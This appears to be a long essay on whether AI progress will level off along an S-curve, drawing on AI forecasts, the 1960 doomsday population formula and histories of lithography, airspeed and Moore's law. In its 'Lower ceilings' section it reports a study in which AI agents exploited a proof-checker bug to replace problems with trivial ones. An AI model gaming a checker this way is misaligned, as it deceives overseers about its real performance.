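The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the argument from institutions in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which they are now expanding into a book. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through a long process that people and organisations control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they do not mean dull or predictable.

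In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan divides this process into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion then begins with a few early users and continues as people adapt their habits and work to the product. Narayanan writes that "adoption happens at human speed". Benchmarks measure the methods, studies of how much a product helps its users measure the products, and surveys and economic statistics measure diffusion. Someone who looks only at benchmarks sees the fastest stage and may assume that the others will move at the same speed.

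This claim about AI's effects could be correct even if AI's abilities kept rising with no sign of levelling off. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about those abilities. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts that examines their essay closely, explains that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complicated, context-dependent work of a real profession. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think benchmarks have led people to overestimate both how good AI is and how fast it is improving. Further progress on real work would require experience of that work, which accumulates only as fast as organisations allow. A hospital, for example, will not let an AI system run a ward for a month to see what it gets wrong.

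This part of their view bears on the S-curve because it gives a reason for ability itself to slow down. As AI masters the tasks that a computer can check, more of the remaining tasks are ones where feedback is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect. The argument is persuasive for medicine and management, but less so for AI research, where the companies own the computers, employ the users and can try a new system the day it is ready. If AI research speeds up first, the resulting systems may need less experience to learn the slower kinds of work. Narayanan still expects "a human bottleneck" to remain even if tasks are fully automated, because people will be left with the work between them, which is essential but hard to specify.

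*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, criticizes a different step in the argument. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. The reply accepts that the impacts may be gradual at first, but argues that the early years of something without precedent would look the same. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that AI will depart from the usual curve, because a slow start fits an ordinary S-curve as well as an exponential or the beginning of an explosion.

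The theory is also hard to test by watching new models. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in September 2025 that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. They were right to be consistent, since if a weak model doesn't support the theory, a strong one shouldn't count against it. But this means that even the remarkable results in mathematics in 2026 don't bear on much of their case. Messy work in ordinary organisations would provide better evidence. If AI systems began to run large parts of a business with little human help within a year or two of becoming able to, that would count heavily against the theory.

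### What careful sceptics concede

The sceptical position has changed as AI has improved. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to it, describes a "responsible AI scepticism" that starts by accepting that progress has been rapid. Responsible sceptics don't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities it plainly has, or confidently predict that it is about to hit a wall. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never reproduce. Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among them.

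They reject what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective. It predicts an intelligence explosion within a few years, superintelligence soon afterwards, and then a very rapid transformation of the world, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale of these changes but not their direction. On these arguments, self-improvement would be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual.

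Nathan Lambert, who works on language models, expresses such scepticism in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is making AI research much easier and that self-improvement is real, but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. In March 2026 he expected at least another year of rapid progress, but found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step. He expected some new abilities that year, but was unsure what the models would master beyond programming and operating computers through text commands. By the end of November, AI had solved one Millennium Prize Problem and helped a mathematician solve another. This does not refute his view of takeoff, but it shows that even a sceptic who expected rapid progress had trouble foreseeing where it would come eight months later.

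After these concessions, little is left of the popular claim that AI is about to level off because everything does. Sceptics can still reasonably forecast that progress will slow as investment stops multiplying, that AI will stay weaker at work it cannot easily practise, and that organisations will take years or decades to make use of it. But this forecast depends on facts about AI, and the general shape of growth curves adds little to it. Williams does not think any of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive. He concludes that sceptics must allow that the believers may be right, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight in their decisions.

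## The case that AI will level off, but far above human ability

An intelligence explosion could be the steep middle of an S-curve. AI would improve faster and faster until it had used up most of the available improvements, and then level off. People who hold this view accept that AI has a ceiling but think it lies far above both human ability and today's systems.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that AI will level off, but far above human ability. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect improvements in software, chip design and chip production each to reach limits eventually.

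In a hyperbolic model, adding a ceiling affects how high AI gets much more than when it gets there. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two, and so on, so that the formula reaches infinity after sixteen years. AI would reach a thousand times its starting level about six days before that date, and a trillion times less than a thousandth of a second before it. No real process could move that fast, since a single training run takes months. Still, the example shows that someone could be right about the date of an explosion without knowing how far it would go.

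### Who owes a model

In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacks the saying "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". The saying may be true, but it doesn't specify when the curve will bend or at what height.

Forecasters have to understand what drives growth to predict a slowdown. In an epidemic, they need to know how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover, and how many people can still catch it. Alexander thinks forecasters understand AI only in part. They know how companies build data centres and what these cost. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data, and nobody really knows why scaling laws work or whether they might stop working.

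He concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should explain why. If they have a model, they should have calculated the obvious quantities, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and be able to say where existing forecasting models go wrong. If they have no model, he thinks they should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

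This is a reasonable demand, and some sceptics meet it. For example, the argument that spending on chips cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year is a simple model with a rough date. But the demand also applies to people who say that AI will level off far above human ability. They too are predicting where a curve will bend, and they need evidence that the ceiling is high.

### Why human level may not be a stopping point

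The best evidence comes from chess and Go, where machines overtook the best humans and kept improving. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating, the highest any human has reached, was 2882, while the strongest programs have ratings above 3,600. Programs earn their ratings against other programs, so the two scales are not strictly comparable. If they were, Carlsen at his best would score less than two points in a hundred games against the strongest programs. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

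Chess also suggests what levelling off far above human ability might look like. The strongest programs draw nearly every game when they play each other from the normal starting position, so computer tournaments start them from positions that favour one side. The curve is nearly flat when measured by results from the normal position, but the programs play at a level no human can approach.

However, few kinds of work have a clear winner the way chess does. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue more generally that computers have advantages over brains that grow with computing power. An AI system can run faster, remember more and pass on what it has learned to any number of exact copies. Even if individual systems stopped improving at about the level of an average person, companies could run millions of them together. So they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least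 if we count groups of AI systems.

Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. It is unclear whether millions of average-level systems could do this. Groups help most when they can divide up the work, but a million average mathematicians might never have the idea that solves a problem. Genewein and colleagues leave open which tasks large groups would be superhuman at.

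There is also a theoretical argument. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, earlier proposed this measure of general intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the AI system, and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect on that task. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more and more closely as they get more computing power, and the theory includes no barrier at human level. The simplest of these approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains. So the theory shows that ability above human level is possible, but not that anyone could get enough computing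 power to reach it.

### Estimates of how much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much effective compute could grow before physical limits stop it, leaving aside human constraints such as regulation.

Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on the human brain. They estimate that a brain does about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime, and assume that training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10²⁹. That is 100,000 times as many, so if each operation were equally useful, software that learned as efficiently as the brain would bring a gain of that size. Software could also surpass the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. They think this adds a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹². The total is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, and they take the middle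 on a logarithmic scale, 10¹³.

The chip estimate has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and it allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If one arithmetic operation involves about ten erasures, the best possible conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly a million times more than today's 10¹³ or so. Current chip technology can provide only about a 200-fold improvement, so the rest depends on a generation of technology that nobody has built. Reversible computing, which avoids erasures, might even get past Landauer's limit.

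The estimate for chip production depends on energy. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold.

The table compares these estimates with the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade. It uses growth in investment as a rough proxy for growth in chip production.

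| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Time to use it up at recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ | 27 years, at 3 times a year |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | 34 years, at 1.5 times a year |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ | 13 years, at 2.5 times a year |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ | a further 23 years, at 2.5 times a year |

An explosion driven only by better software could therefore raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹³. With better chips as well, the factor would be 10¹⁹, and with more chips too, 10²⁴ on Earth alone.

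It is hard to say what a factor of 10¹³ would mean for ability. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. If algorithms also improved threefold in each of the four years between them, effective compute rose nearly a millionfold. That jump took models from struggling to keep a story consistent for a page to passing professional exams. A factor of 10¹³ is a little more than two jumps of that size. Two more such jumps beyond GPT-6 would probably take AI far past people in many areas, though the later jumps might bring smaller gains.

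The software figure is also much less certain than its derivation may suggest. In an online discussion of a related Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the paper's author says he estimated the gains beyond the brain by asking various people to guess their size and then having others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider, with a greater chance of a really dramatic explosion. A wider range should also include a greater chance of a small one.

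Genewein and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but they calculate that another decade of recent trends would multiply effective compute by about 10¹⁰, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people on Earth. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. So the amount of work AI does could keep growing for a long time even if its abilities stopped improving.

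### Lower ceilings

These estimates of how much computing AI could use are a poor guide to what AI could achieve with it, because more intelligence helps little with some problems. Chaotic systems, such as the billiard balls in Mukunda's example, are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore extends a forecast by the same fixed amount. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by less than a week, and a thousand times as precisely by about twenty days. In markets, better AI gives a trader little advantage if the other traders have it too.

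But many hard problems have good approximate solutions. Genewein and colleagues point out that playing provably perfect chess would require searching an impossibly large number of positions, yet programs play superbly without doing so. Some supposed limits are only conjectures. Many computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. In 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it.

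Another reply is that AI may have a different ceiling for each kind of task. It could be far better than people at proving theorems and still worse at judging whether a business partner is trustworthy. The claim that AI levelled off above human ability would then be true only of some tasks. An explosion could also stall because AI has a low ceiling on a single task that the explosion depends on.

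Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suggests that there may be such a ceiling because current models learn mostly from human writing and so may be unable to go beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. This example doesn't settle the question, because a person with the same library would almost certainly fail too. It took many scientists more than two centuries of observation and argument to get from Newton to Einstein. The example does suggest that new concepts may require experiments as well as more thinking.

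AI also needs feedback to improve, and people find it hard to grade work that is better than their own. Automatic grading can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. If companies trained AI on scores like these, it would get better at fooling the checker rather than at mathematics. This is a serious obstacle, but it would not necessarily keep AI near human level, because a well-built checker can verify a proof that no person could have found.

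The need for experiments and money may make AI level off at a still lower point. A million automated researchers could think of new drugs quickly, but they would still have to wait to see how patients responded. Building a chip factory takes years. Using the energy that Davidson and colleagues consider available on Earth would mean covering a large part of the planet with solar panels, which people might reasonably refuse to do. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that progress could slow long before it reaches the physical limits. Aircraft are a precedent, since the airspeed record has stood for decades even though rockets fly many times faster.

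### The population forecast for 2026

World population is a well-documented case of growth that seemed to be heading for infinity. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* that predicted the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), said the exact day was a joke. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

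The joke rested on a serious argument. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted the logistic model for fruit flies in a bottle, which compete for food and space, but thought people were different because they communicate. People can cooperate against nature, so a larger population may develop better technology and living conditions, and therefore grow faster. They expressed this as:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

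N is the population, a is a constant, and k determines how strong the feedback is. If k is very large, growth is almost exponential. If k is 1, the equation becomes dN/dt = aN², the simplest hyperbolic equation. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found a k of 0.99. With that value, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the final date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

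| Year | Formula (billions, approximate) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 40 | 8.0 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula was fairly accurate until about 1993. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby, who studies complex systems, published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

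By then, the growth rate had been falling for about two decades. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) dates its peak to the 1960s, just as the forecast came out. In the late 1960s, the population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%, and it got far enough ahead of the forecast to stay ahead for decades. By 1987, the formula required growth of about 2.5% a year, but the actual rate had dropped below 2%.

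Cohen attributes the slowdown to people choosing to have fewer children, which the formula did not allow for. A shortage of food or space did not cause it. Shendruk reports that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The population has reached about 8.3 billion, and DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead.

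Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some kind of control to keep the population within bounds. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that stopping growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and it has since fallen by close to that much. They discussed laws and heavy taxes on large families as ways to achieve this, but in most countries parents chose to have fewer children without such pressure.

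The forecast failed because one step in the feedback loop stopped. Larger populations still produced better technology and more wealth, but parents no longer used the extra wealth to have more children. In AI, the equivalent step is companies using the gains from AI to build better AI. Competition gives them a strong reason to continue, but regulation or a public backlash could stop them. The loop could also weaken for technical reasons, if extra automated researchers did little to improve the next system.

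Von Foerster's hyperbolic forecast failed even though its formula had a plausible mechanism behind it and fit nearly two thousand years of data, far more than anyone has for AI. A good fit to the past and a plausible mechanism are therefore not enough to justify trusting such a forecast. The case also shows that growth can slow for reasons unrelated to physical limits.

But it is weak evidence that AI progress will bend soon. Parents had reasons to want smaller families, while AI companies want more automated researchers and can copy them in minutes. The population also kept growing after hyperbolic growth ended, and has nearly tripled since 1960. Logistic curves have erred in the opposite direction by predicting too little growth, as Pearl and Reed's did when it set too low a ceiling for the American population.

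## Did past technologies improve along S-curves?

People who call AI an exception and people who expect it to level off usually both assume that earlier technologies improved along S-curves. Researchers who checked this assumption against long records of performance and cost found curves of several shapes. Some technologies did not improve for years and then improved suddenly, while others became cheaper at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades.

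### Performance tends to jump

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether 14 technologies in four markets had improved along S-curves. They thought the usual belief that technologies do so rested on scattered evidence and some circular definitions. For each market they tracked the attribute on which products mainly competed, such as printer resolution. A single S-curve did not fit the data. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

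Rival technologies also did not follow the theory, which predicts that a new technology will start below the old one, overtake it once and stay ahead. Liquid-crystal monitors overtook the older cathode-ray monitors in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and retook the lead permanently in 2001.

Sood and Tellis repeated the exercise with two statisticians in 2012, using 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. Their data covered 804 technology-years, where a technology-year is one year in the life of one technology. The team hid the most recent five years of each record, fitted nine models to the rest, and checked which model came closest to the hidden years. Their own model, Step and Wait, assumes that performance stays constant, jumps, and then stays constant again. The table gives the median error for six of the nine models.

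| Model | Shape | Error using past performance only | Error with added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and Wait | Steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat line | 0.24 | not tested |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Constant doubling time | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The added information included the year the technology came out and the number of technologies competing with it. Without this information, assuming that nothing would change for five years gave better forecasts than any of the S-curves, and much better forecasts than an exponential.

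This result should be treated with some caution, because the researchers designed the winning model and their data favour it. They recorded only the best product on sale, so a year without a better product looks flat even if laboratories were making progress. The model's advantage also depends on how error is measured. When error was measured as a percentage of actual performance, the step, logistic, Gompertz and exponential models with the added information all tied at 7%. Because a curve can describe the previous fifty years but still predict the next five poorly, the study is stronger evidence against forecasting with S-curves than against using them to describe past progress.

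It also shows that a period without improvement may mean little. The model's average predicted wait between improvements was 1.25 years for magnetic storage but almost 20 years for incandescent lamps, so five years without progress would be alarming for magnetic storage but normal for the lamps. LED lighting had been on sale since 1965, yet all eight models that Sood and colleagues compared technology by technology were far off in predicting its performance in the years withheld from them.

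Exponential growth was not a general rule either. People have applied the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, to many technologies besides chips, but only two of the 25 technologies, fibre optics and wireless data transfer, improved at about that pace or faster. Incandescent lamps improved by about 2% a year, which means doubling every 35 years. Kryder's law, a version for magnetic storage, implies a doubling every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months.

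### Costs fall more regularly

Costs look much less erratic. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data before a given year, forecasting the years after it, and measuring the error.

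Two of the formulas matter here. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = a·e^(−mt)

The other is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units ever produced:

cost = b·x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because total production also tended to grow exponentially, roughly as x = c·e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives Moore's law, with w = m/g, so the two formulas make almost the same predictions.

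Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose production rises by 20% a year and cost falls by 10% a year. Total production then doubles in just under four years, and under Wright's law each doubling cuts the cost by a third. If yearly production stopped rising, the next doubling would take six years, the one after that twelve, and the next twenty-four. Each doubling would still cut the cost by a third, but the cost would fall more and more slowly. Under Moore's law, it would keep falling by 10% a year. We can't tell from the data which law is right, because production of these technologies rarely stopped growing. The difference matters for AI because the growth in spending has to end at some point.

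Later work supports the regularity. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied a version of Moore's law with random shocks to 53 technologies and found that it predicted the size of its forecast errors well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law with Wright's law again and found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law forecast too high or too low, the other usually did too.

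Nagy and colleagues found that exponential improvement was common. They quote Bill Gates, who called it rare and thought that computing had confused people about it. Computing did improve unusually fast, but its costs followed the same kind of formula as those of other industries.

None of the six formulas is an S-curve, so the study did not test one directly. It does show that formulas that never level off made reasonably good forecasts over periods of up to four decades. The errors were still large. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

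Costs probably look smoother than performance for two reasons. An industry's average cost combines many products and factories, which hides the jumps that appear when only the best product is tracked. The data also leave out most technologies that stalled and disappeared, where a levelling-off would be easiest to find. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of figures, and they note that production rarely fell much in their database.

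### Disk drives

S-curves fit the history of some technologies well. In 1992 Clayton Christensen, who later wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the components of computer disk drives. He found that, across the industry, individual components improved along S-curves, and that the curves were useful for describing how new components replaced old ones.

S-curves were much less useful to a company deciding when to switch. Progress flattened at different levels in different firms, and some firms got far more out of an old component than rivals who had moved on. A forecast could itself cause the flattening, because managers who believed that a component was mature moved their engineers to its successor. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes Christensen's finding as a self-fulfilling prediction. The firms that hurried to new components gained no advantage over those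 that kept improving the old ones.

This complicates any argument based on a flattening curve. If AI companies stopped training larger models because they expected small gains, the record would look as if larger models had stopped bringing gains, whether or not the companies were right.

### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer lines let them fit more on a chip. Machines of the late 1960s printed lines 10 to 15 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and by 1994 the best machines printed lines well under one micron wide.

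Henderson spent two years studying the companies that made these machines and interviewed more than a hundred people. Her charts of line width against time and research effort looked like textbook S-curves, with progress slowing and becoming more expensive. But experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, and it still dominated the industry.

The experts had good physics. The narrowest line a machine can print is:

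line width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens. The constant k depends on the rest of the process, including the chemicals on the wafer, and experts put it at about 1. A larger lens prints finer lines but reduces the depth of focus, the margin for focusing error, which is 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Manufacturers thought this depth had to be at least three times the line width. With k at 1, the depth of focus divided by the line width is 0.5/NA, which falls to 3 when NA reaches 0.167. By this reasoning, lenses could not grow past that point, and only a shorter wavelength would print finer lines.

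The table shows how the limit changed as these assumptions changed. The first four rows use Henderson's figures, and the last uses typical figures for machines of the 2010s.

| Situation | Wavelength (microns) | NA | k | Narrowest line (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit forecast in the late 1970s | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| With larger lenses | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
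| With better chemicals and control as well | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Machines of the 2010s | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The formula for line width held throughout, but the forecasts failed because the experts had treated the industry's limits at the time as physical limits. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the line width, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Nikon and Canon entered the business and made lenses that had seemed impossible a few years earlier. Better coatings and tighter control of production lowered k.

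By 1994 experts had lowered the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years, which was also wrong. Griff Resor describes a later plan for the industry to stop using optical methods before lines shrank to 0.10 microns, which "didn't last long". Even optimists misjudged how the technology would advance. Burggraaf (1999), in *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond*, saw signs that engineers could extend it to a wavelength of 0.157 microns. The industry later gave up on that wavelength and instead put water between the lens and the wafer, which is why the NA in the last row of the table can exceed 1.

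In theory, the alternatives to optical lithography had plenty of room to improve. Fabian Pease recalls that researchers using electron beams had made features of 0.01 microns by about 1963. But electron beams were too slow for mass production, and X-rays needed fragile masks and very expensive sources. IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, the X-ray effort rested mostly on the false assumption that optical methods could not get past 0.25 microns. The alternatives also had to make finer and finer lines to compete. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines for lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 such machines had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

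Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, explain why old technologies can last so long. They studied ten transitions between generations of lithography from 1972 to 2009. How quickly a new generation took over depended on whether the complements it needed, such as masks and coatings, were ready, and on how much the old generation could improve through better lenses and materials. Kapoor said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that superior performance was only a very small part of the explanation. One new technology was three or four times better than its predecessor but lacked an essential complement. Under industry plans, new technologies were supposed to reach the mainstream in three to five years, but more often than not they took twice as long, and many never arrived.

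The case shows the danger of trusting physical limits that contain hidden assumptions about engineering. It is less clear how often such limits turn out to be wrong, since Henderson chose lithography because it kept improving for so much longer than expected. Her paper does mention similar surprises, though. For example, gas lighting improved so much when it had to compete with electric light that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company.

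### The airspeed record

The airspeed record is a better example of an S-curve, at least for the field as a whole. Aircraft flew at about 75 km/h in 1909. The table shows some of the official records that followed.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
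| 1961 | F-4 Phantom | Turbojet | 2,585 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12 | Turbojet, partly working as a ramjet | 3,331 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet, partly working as a ramjet | 3,530 |

The speed of piston aircraft levelled off early. In 1989, a modified piston fighter reached about 850 km/h, only 13% faster than the Me 209 had flown in 1939. Jet engines raised the overall speed record much further, more than tripling it in the twenty years after 1945. It rose by another 6% between 1965 and 1976, and has not risen since.

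Alexander gives two causes on Astral Codex Ten, the limit of ramjets and a lack of will, and the second is more convincing. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, reached about 7,270 km/h with a pilot on board. A bomber carried it into the air, so it doesn't hold the record, which requires an aircraft to take off by itself. Engineers therefore knew how to fly twice as fast as the present record nine years before it was set. But satellites took over much of the SR-71's spying, airlines found that passengers would not pay enough for supersonic flight, and there was little other reason to buy a faster plane.

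### Moore's law

In the same period, chips kept improving. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extended a short trend and predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would rise a thousandfold in ten years. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024. That is just over 26 doublings in 53 years, or about one every two years.

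No single technique could have done this. Lithography changed as described above, and chipmakers also redesigned the transistors. When smaller transistors leaked too much current, chipmakers replaced the insulating material, then built part of the transistor as an upright fin to control the current better, and later surrounded the channel that carries the current with the gate that controls it. Each change eased a limit that would otherwise have slowed the whole field.

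Other measures of the same chips did level off. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose from under one million in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, about five thousandfold. In the next twenty years it rose by only about 60%, because faster chips ran too hot. Chipmakers instead used the extra transistors to do more calculations at the same time. In 2010, a graph of clock speed would have looked like a nearly finished S-curve, while a graph of transistor counts would have looked exponential.

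People also use the term "Moore's law" loosely. Moore said in 1995 that it was applied to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) warned that the law was in danger of losing its meaning. Sood and colleagues argue that unless someone states how steep the line should be, the law can fit too many outcomes and is easy to apply in hindsight.

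### Choosing the unit afterwards

The S-curve has the same weakness. Suppose each generation of technology in a field follows a perfect S-curve. If every generation has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and a new one arrives every ten years, the field grows exponentially, tenfold per decade. If each generation instead arrives in half the time of the one before, the field grows faster and faster. If each adds only half as much as the one before, the field levels off. All three fields follow a series of S-curves, so we can't predict how a field will grow just from knowing that it follows such a series, whether the curves are added or multiplied.

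Anyone who can choose the unit after seeing the data can therefore always find an S-curve, by saying that the technology has reached its ceiling if progress stops, or that a new S-curve has begun if it continues. The choice often depends on what things are called. Since about 2019, chipmakers have printed their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of 0.0135 microns. Engineers used to call this method soft X-ray lithography. If they still did, they would say that X-rays had replaced optical lithography, four decades later than expected, instead of saying that optical lithography had moved to a shorter wavelength. Similarly, Nvidia's figure of 208 billion transistors on a chip depends on counting two joined pieces of silicon as one chip, which is how the company sells them.

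Henderson noticed that this can make a theory look better than it is. If X-ray machines had replaced optical lithography on schedule in the 1980s, historians could have said that the wavelength of light had always made this inevitable. Their formula would have seemed to prove it, because nobody would have discovered that lenses could be eight times larger.

People on both sides of the AI debate can use this freedom. Sceptics can treat slower gains from larger language models as the top of AI's S-curve, then treat the rapid improvement of reasoning models as a separate curve that will soon flatten too. Believers can dismiss every plateau as the end of one generation of the technology until the whole field has been flat for decades.

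A fair test would fix several choices before the results come in:

- the unit, such as one training method or all AI systems on the market
- the measure of performance, and whether the chart plots it against time, money or computing power
- the rival forecasts, including steps and no change as well as an S-curve and an exponential
- the height of the ceiling, and how long performance must stay flat before it counts as levelling off

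For example, a sceptic could predict that the best Epoch Capabilities Index score of any released model will rise by less each year from 2027 to 2030, and say what score it will approach. An exponential forecast of time horizons could be made alongside it. The last choice in the list is the hardest for AI. The best score changes only when a company releases a better model, so the record rises in steps. A flat stretch would have to be much longer than the usual gap between leading models to be evidence of a slowdown.

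### What AI would be an exception to

If past technologies did not all follow one curve, continued improvement alone would not make AI an exception. Even decades of exponential improvement would not be unique to AI, because transistors and, more slowly, beer also improved exponentially for decades. A high growth rate would not be so unusual either. Sood and colleagues found that technologies introduced more recently tended to improve faster, with a correlation of over 0.6 between growth rate and date of introduction.

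That pattern compares different technologies, though, and does not show any one of them speeding up throughout its life, as AI would in an intelligence explosion. Neither the cost nor the performance records contain a clear precedent for this. So fairly ordinary evidence is enough to support the claim that AI will keep improving for another decade, but showing that its progress will keep accelerating requires evidence about AI itself.

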